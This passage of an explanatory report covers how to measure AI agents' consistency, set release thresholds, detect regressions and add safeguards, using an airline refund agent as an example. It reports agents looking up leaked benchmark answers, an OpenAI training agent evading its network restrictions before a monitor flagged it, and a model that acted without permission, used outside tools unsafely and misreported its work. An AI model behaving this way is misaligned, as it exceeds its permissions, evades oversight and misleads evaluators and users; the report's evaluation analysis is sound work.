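The same table supports Princeton's main finding. The overall score correlates strongly with accuracy but rises by only about 0.026 for every ten percentage points of accuracy. Without the Brier part of the score, the correlation falls to about 0.55, and the top agent leads the bottom one by only 0.06, although it is more than four times as accurate. The small overall gain therefore probably overstates how much more consistent and robust the newer agents are.

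However, two features of the scale make progress look slower than it is. Every agent scores at least 0.84 for robustness, which makes up a third of the average, so that third has little room to rise. The consistency part also gives full credit for repeated failure. An agent that used to fail a task in all five runs and now succeeds in three therefore loses nearly all of its outcome consistency on that task, although most buyers would call the change an improvement.

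The separate measures are more informative than the average. Two agents on the leaderboard have similar accuracy, 50.3% and 52.8%, but the first scores 0.99 for robustness and 0.55 for outcome consistency, while the second scores 0.85 and 0.73. An airline whose customers phrase requests unpredictably might prefer the first agent, while one that mostly worries about treating identical claims alike might prefer the second.

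### How agents could reach GAIA's answers

An accuracy score can be wrong if an agent finds the answers instead of working them out. While preparing the final version of the study, the Princeton team audited its GAIA scaffold and fixed three problems that let the agent do this. The team removed the correct answers from the task files and blocked the common sites that hosted copies of them, including pages on Hugging Face, where developers share models and data. It also removed the name "GAIA" from the full paths to the attachments that come with some questions, because the agent could use the name to identify the benchmark and work out what to search for.

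Other evaluators have had the same trouble. NIST reports that the company Scale AI found that models had used search tools to look up the answers to benchmark questions.

Leaked answers can raise an agent's accuracy, but their effect on consistency depends on how regularly the agent uses them. Suppose an agent without leaked answers gets each of 100 questions right half the time, so its accuracy is 50% and its long-run outcome consistency is 0. If it finds leaked answers to 20 of the questions in every run, its accuracy rises to 60% and its consistency to 0.20. The agent now looks more capable and more dependable, but neither gain would carry over to questions without leaked answers.

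An irregular leak instead lowers consistency. If an agent would always fail a question without the leak but finds a copy of the answer in half its runs, its consistency on that question falls from 1 to 0. Leaks can also inflate robustness, because rewording a question is less likely to make an agent fail if it copies the answer.

The audit also found faults that caused agents to fail. For example, a missing software component made the agent fail every question with an Excel spreadsheet attached. Such failures lower accuracy but raise apparent consistency, because the agent fails in the same way each time. The team fixed these faults along with the leaks, so the effect of the leaks alone cannot be determined from a change in GAIA scores between the preprint and the final version. The τ-bench tasks run in a closed simulation without web access, so agents cannot reach online copies.

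### What repeated runs on business tasks show

Several groups outside Princeton have published results from repeated runs on tasks closer to an airline's. The clearest case of reliability rising with accuracy comes from Salesforce, which sells customer-management software. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) ran 16 systems three times on 555 tasks such as returns, money transfers and appointments. A run passed only if it met all of the task's conditions, which could cover the final records, the order of steps and forbidden actions.

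Microsoft and several universities produced the 507-task benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. *BizAgentBench* (2026) ran long business tasks up to three times each. The table shows selected results from all three benchmarks. Because success in 20 runs is much harder than success in three, figures in the last column can be compared only within a benchmark.

| Benchmark and number of runs | Model | Accuracy | Tasks solved in every run |
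|---|---|---|---|
| *CRM-Agent-Bench*, 3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 73.5% |
| | Nemotron Super 3 120B | 67.3% | 51.0% |
| | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 65.1% | 55.0% |
| | GPT-4.1 Nano | 63.1% | 52.4% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, 20 | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| *BizAgentBench*, 3 | GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 40.0% |
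| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 43.3% | 26.0% |
| | GLM-5.3-Flash | 43.3% | 22.0% |

Across Salesforce's 16 systems, the correlation between accuracy and the rate of success in all three runs is about 0.98. The most accurate system was also the one that most often succeeded in all three. Some systems ranked differently on the two measures, such as Claude Opus 5, which came second for accuracy but sixth for success in all three runs, though less than two percentage points behind second place.

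Much of this correlation is arithmetic, because pass^3 has to lie between a³ and a, where a is the system's accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash could have scored anywhere from 63% to 86%, and its 78% is about two-thirds of the way up that range. GPT-4.1 Nano could have scored from 25% to 63%, and its 52% is slightly further up. The more accurate system solved more tasks on all three attempts, which is what a customer cares about, but it was no more repeatable than the other system relative to the range its accuracy allowed.

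The Microsoft benchmark is the best evidence on the other side. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than one percentage point in accuracy, well within the margin of error, yet Astra solved 47% of the tasks in all 20 runs and Kimi-K3 only 18%. The published standard errors fit this pattern. They imply that success rates varied more from task to task for Astra (a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points) than for Kimi-K3 (about 35). Much like Agent A in the earlier example, Astra tended either to succeed consistently on a task or to fail it consistently, which its accuracy alone would not have shown.

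The two models with 43.3% accuracy in *BizAgentBench* may not be another such pair, because the difference between their results of 26% and 22% could easily be chance. The paper's percentages imply only 50 tasks, so the difference is two tasks (13 versus 11).

A model's reliability can depend on the software around it. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared agents that typed commands in a terminal with agents that used a web browser, on tasks in ServiceNow, a business software platform. The two designs had similar success rates, but with GPT-5.4 the terminal agent had a 45.5% chance of completing every sampled example of a type of task, against 15.2% for the web agent. With two Claude models, the web agent had the higher chance. These figures measure consistency across different examples of a task rather than repeated runs of one example, so they are closer to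 what an airline with many similar refunds would want to know.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee that an agent follows rules, either. On the 165 Salesforce tasks that prohibited particular actions or changes, Nemotron Super 3 120B had the highest compliance rate, 95.2%, although it ranked 14th of 16 for accuracy in that round. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate, complied in 92.1% of cases. A weaker agent may break fewer rules partly because it gets less done, so its higher compliance rate is no reason to prefer it. The airline would still have to check compliance separately for either agent.

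The buyer's premise that the newer model is more accurate also needs testing. On the Microsoft tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3%, below the older GPT-5.4's 65.4%. On the Salesforce tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6, both on average and in how often it succeeded on every attempt. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall accuracy in the Microsoft study, but it succeeded in 50% of runs on travel and hospitality bookings, the category closest to an airline's work, compared with 68% for GPT-5.4.

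## Deciding on release, and testing again after changes

The airline has measured its refund agent and now has to decide whether to release it. If it required only a minimum average score, good results on one measure could make up for bad results on another. Suppose one agent reaches the right outcome on 99% of requests, keeps 99% of its accuracy when customers reword them, and avoids severe failures in 96% of runs. Another scores 97%, 97% and 100%. Both average 98%, but the first would have 40 severe failures per thousand requests, such as paying a stranger or revealing another customer's data.

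Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint for this reason. They suggest that organisations set minimums for consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a sandboxed pilot to production, much as aircraft systems must be certified before they enter service. They propose no figures for these minimums. Huo and colleagues advise separate criteria for correct function, safety and compliance, stated as rates over many runs, and a complete test in a close copy of the production environment. They note that there is no accepted standard for how much testing is enough, so each company has to choose and defend its own.

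The airline might set minimums like these. The percentages are invented, and the last column gives the smallest test that could support each one with 95% confidence.

| Requirement | Minimum | Independent runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome on the usual mix of requests | 99% | 299 |
| Right outcome on reworded requests | 98% | 149 |
| Right outcome when the booking lookup times out | 95% | 59 |
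| No payment to the wrong person and no exposure of another customer's data | 99.9% | 2,995 |

An agent that misses any of these minimums stays out of production, however well it does on the others.

### How many runs a threshold takes

If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance of passing 299 in a row, which is just under 5%. A worse agent has an even smaller chance. A clean result therefore supports the claim of at least 99% success with 95% confidence. For any minimum p, the number of runs is

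n = ln(0.05) / ln(p),

rounded up. When p is close to 1, this is about 3 divided by the tolerated failure rate, so going from 99% to 99.9% takes ten times as many runs.

The smallest test also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% would pass the 299-run test only 22% of the time, and one at 99.9% would pass 74% of the time. The airline can make the test fairer by adding runs and allowing a few failures. At most one failure in 473 runs, or two in 628, supports the same 99% claim. The agent at 99.9% would pass the 628-run version 97% of the time.

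The airline has to choose one of these rules before it starts testing. If it repeats the 299-run test until the agent passes, an agent that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has about a 22% chance of passing within five attempts. Developers who repair the agent after a failure should test it on new requests, because they may have fixed only the cases they saw.

### Why repeated runs of a few tasks count for less

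The airline could reach 300 runs by testing 30 requests ten times each, but runs of the same request tend to end the same way. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of one task, and the tester runs each task m times, then N runs in total carry about as much information about the overall success rate as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With ρ = 0.5, the airline's 300 runs are worth about 55. If every request always ends the same way, ρ is 1 and the runs are worth only 30. Thirty clean results show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

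The correlation equals the variance in success rates between tasks divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate. The figures for GPT-6 Astra in Microsoft's benchmark of 507 business tasks imply a correlation of about 0.87. Running each task 20 times therefore gave little more evidence than running it once about how often the model would succeed on new tasks, though the repetition was still necessary for measuring consistency.

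If every run passes, the tester cannot estimate ρ, because there are no failures to check for clustering. The airline should therefore draw 299 different requests from its operational profile, run each once, and measure consistency in a separate test. It should also spread the runs over several days, so that a period of light server load doesn't affect them all.

### Failures too rare to test for

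If the airline will accept one exposure of customer data in 100,000 requests, it would need about 300,000 test runs without an exposure to show that the agent meets that limit. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so the tests would cost $1.5 million to $4.5 million. The airline would have to pay this again for each new version. Showing that an aircraft meets aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

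The airline can sometimes establish a lower failure rate with the same number of runs by testing only the situations in which a severe failure is possible. Suppose the agent can pay the wrong person only when two customers share a name, and one request in 1,000 involves a shared name. About 3,000 runs on such requests without a wrong payment would show that fewer than one in 1,000 of them goes wrong, which is less than one in a million of all requests. This works only if the failure cannot happen any other way, which the airline can ensure by design, for instance with a payment tool that sends money only to the card used for the booking.

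### What changes after release

The agent, its environment and its users can all change after a test, which researchers call drift. The examples below are invented.

| Source of drift | Example for the refund agent | Whether the airline would know |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider updates the model without changing its name | Only if the provider announces it |
| Instructions | A developer asks for a warmer tone, and the agent starts granting exceptions | Yes |
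| Tools and data | A database update renames the field that marks a fare as refundable | Yes, but the agent's developers may not |
| Policy | The airline extends its refund period, but the agent still reads the old document | Yes, but the agent's developers may not |
| Users | A storm brings thousands of disputed requests | Only if it monitors the mix of requests |

Warnings about drift are easier to find than documented cases. Bhardwaj describes a customer support agent that sends 93% of tickets to the right department on Monday but only 71% by Wednesday, after the provider silently updates the model. He calls this the "daily reality" of engineering teams but names no company or incident, so it is best treated as an illustration.

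There is better evidence that a new model can do worse than an older one, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 did on the business benchmarks described earlier. But those were separately named models, so a customer could test the new one before switching. Thoughtworks' healthcare agent, with its outdated diagnosis codes, is a documented case of data drift.

The airline can test its own edits before it releases them, but it needs scheduled tests to catch the effects of changes made by others. Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning evaluations at regular intervals to detect unnoticed declines in reliability. The airline should also ask its provider for a fixed version of the model, if one is available.

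A scheduled test on old requests cannot detect a change in the customers, so the airline also has to count the types of request it receives and look at live conversations. Huo and colleagues suggest setting automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, having experts regularly read a sample of trajectories, and matching each user's complaint to the trajectory behind it.

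### Comparing two versions

In conventional software, regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change, and a new failure usually means that the change broke something. A refund agent that succeeds 93% of the time will fail some tests whether or not anything has changed, so the tester has to determine whether the new version fails more often than chance would explain.

The number of runs needed for each version depends on the two success rates, p₁ and p₂. If p̄ is their average, then

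n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms, whether apparent improvements or declines, to 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

| Old version | New version | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 71% | 47 |
| 93% | 88% | about 540 |
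| 99% | 98% | about 2,300 |

The bottom row matters most to an airline with a reliable agent. In that row, the new version fails twice as many customers as the old one, but the tester needs thousands of runs to detect the difference. Running both versions on the same requests can reduce the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty between requests then cancel out.

A test can show no significant decline simply because it was too small. With 47 runs per version, a fall from 93% to 88% would go undetected about 87% of the time. If the airline ran 50 test requests a day, it would probably notice a fall to 71% within a day, but it would need about 11 days of results to have the same chance of noticing a fall to 88%. Checking every day at the 5% significance level would produce a false alarm about once every 20 days.

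### How AgentAssay reaches a verdict

AgentAssay, an open-source tool that Bhardwaj released in March 2026, automates such comparisons and returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. To check an agent against a minimum success rate, it calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. For example, if the minimum is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, the interval is about 79% to 96% after 50 runs and 83% to 94% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs, the lower end is just above 85% and the agent passes.

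AgentAssay compares two versions of an agent and fails the new one if the decline is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum set in advance. It passes the new version if there is no significant decline and the test had enough statistical power to detect one. A pass allows release if the tests also covered enough of the agent's tools and behaviour. A fail blocks release, and a person decides if the verdict is inconclusive.

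The minimum size creates a problem that Bhardwaj's proof does not account for. If the true decline equals the minimum, the observed decline will be smaller than the minimum in about half of all tests, so the tool can catch only about half of such regressions. An airline that needs to catch a five-point decline should set the minimum below five points.

AgentAssay also corrects for testing many scenarios at once. With 50 independent scenarios and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, an unchanged agent would fail at least one 92% of the time. The tool therefore requires the most significant result to have a p-value of 0.1% or less, instead of 5%, and relaxes this threshold slightly for each result after that.

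It saves runs by using Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence after each run and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the airline wants to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, with a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good agent and a 10% chance of wrongly passing a bad one. The score starts at zero. Each success adds ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.12, and each failure adds ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69. The agent passes when the score falls to −2.25 and fails when it rises to 2.89.

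Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. By Wald's formula, the test takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half as many as a fixed-size test. The average rises to about 80 runs if the true rate is around 85%.

### AgentAssay's results and limits

Bhardwaj tried the tool on agents for online shopping, customer support and programming, using five models and 7,605 runs that cost $227 in total. Sequential testing reduced the number of runs per check from 100 to 22. But the agents in this comparison passed every run, so the test stopped at the same early point each time. It would save fewer runs on an agent that sometimes fails.

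No success rate fell during the experiment, and Bhardwaj did not deliberately introduce any regressions, so the results don't show how often AgentAssay catches a regression. He says experiments with deliberate regressions are still in preparation.

This also makes his most striking result hard to interpret. AgentAssay can summarise each trajectory in 14 numbers, which cover things like the tools used, the number of steps and the cost of the run, and then test whether two sets of runs differ. Bhardwaj reports that this method detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time (79% elsewhere in the paper), compared with 0% for tests of success alone. When there is no known change to find, some of those detections could be false alarms. A real difference may also be harmless, as when the refund agent looks up the payment method earlier than before. A detected difference is therefore a good reason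 to read some trajectories, but not to block a release.

The paper claims a 100% saving for checks that use only stored trajectories. As Bhardwaj acknowledges, these checks cannot test a new version, which has no stored trajectories yet. The airline can reuse the old version's runs as a baseline, but it must still pay for new ones. The experimental runs were also short, averaging between about 100 and 560 tokens and costing less than half a cent each, so they provide little evidence about long conversations. The statistical methods are well established, and the airline could use them without relying on these results.

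### What the surrounding system can contain

Customers experience the reliability of the whole system, which can be higher than the agent's. If the agent proposes a $3,200 refund on a $320 ticket and the payment tool rejects it, the agent has failed but the customer's account is still correct. The airline can add several safeguards like this, though each has drawbacks and misses some errors.

Permission limits cost little to run. *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, an opinion article in TechRadar by the technology chief of the software company Diagrid, warns that companies often give an agent's tools access to a whole database when the task needs only a small part of it. The airline could restrict the refund agent's lookup tool to the verified customer's bookings. Limits still miss mistakes within the permitted range. A $500 cap on each refund would not stop 1,000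 wrong refunds of $320 each, so the airline would also want to cap the daily total.

Validation checks a proposed action before it takes effect, for example by comparing the refund with the fare and the booking. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong action on 2% of 100,000 requests, and the check catches 90% of those but also blocks 1% of correct actions. It stops 1,800 errors, lets 200 through, and blocks 980 correct actions. Staff then have 2,780 blocked actions to review, which costs $13,900 at $5 per review. A check that examines only payments will not detect refunds that the agent wrongly refused.

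With resumable steps, the software saves the agent's progress after each step, so a ten-step task that fails at step nine can continue from there. If each step has a 10% chance of failing, the agent runs about 11 steps on average to finish the task with saved progress, and about 19 if it restarts after each failure. The TechRadar article recommends this approach but gives no measurements, and its author's company has a commercial interest in the subject. Saved progress also preserves mistakes, so an agent that misread the fare conditions at step three will resume at step nine with the same misreading.

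Human approval can catch errors that no rule anticipates. Rabanser and colleagues credit it with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite the assistants' imperfect reliability. It is also the most expensive safeguard. Reviewing 1,000 refunds a day at three minutes each would take 50 hours of staff time. Reviewers also still miss errors, particularly on difficult cases. Huo and colleagues advise companies to decide which actions need approval beforehand, which need only a later check, and which the agent can take alone. They also advise preparing a way to undo mistakes.

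Several safeguards are stronger than one only if they fail for different reasons. If the validation check catches 90% of errors and a reviewer catches 80% of the rest, a 2% error rate falls to 0.04%. But if the agent, the check and the reviewer all rely on the same outdated policy document, all three will approve the same wrong refund.

Even a safeguard that works may act too slowly. In a training run at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, an agent meant to stay offline got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A refund agent handling 400 requests an hour would handle 1,000 in that time, so the airline should let its monitoring software suspend payments automatically.

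### How companies decide in practice

Surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat suggest that companies have become more cautious about letting automated tests decide on a release (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The surveys asked whether organisations let certain production changes go ahead on automated evaluation results without human review, or were building systems to allow this within a year. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 75% chose one of those answers in July and 56% in August.

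The 56% is made up of 32% who already allowed such changes, though only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% who were working towards allowing them. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% said their organisations did not deploy autonomous agents. The 56% figure therefore comes from about 118 people, which would mean a margin of error of about nine percentage points even in a random sample. The two surveys used separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The August group also included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but that figure fell among them too, from 88% to 61%. The decline is probably real within VentureBeat's audience, but it may not hold for companies in general, and the survey results don't show why it happened.

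One possible reason is that internal tests often miss problems. In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before deployment said that at least one agent or other language-model feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure for customers in the previous 12 months. This figure doesn't measure how often releases fail, because a company with one failure in 100 releases counts the same as a company whose only release failed. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools still rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys, so companies were not giving up on automated tests.

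On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. In some tests it carried on without asking for permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done.

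Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting back to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model completed tasks better, but this did not make up for those shortcomings, though it might have in an average score. The improvement and the shortcomings may be connected. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished, and Jain said it was hard to make an agent persist through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope.

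The news reports give no scores or thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI had set its minimum in advance. An airline cannot assume that a model OpenAI releases will meet the airline's own minimums. A more persistent model might complete more refunds but also look for a workaround when the payment tool rejects one, so the airline would need to test for both before switching.
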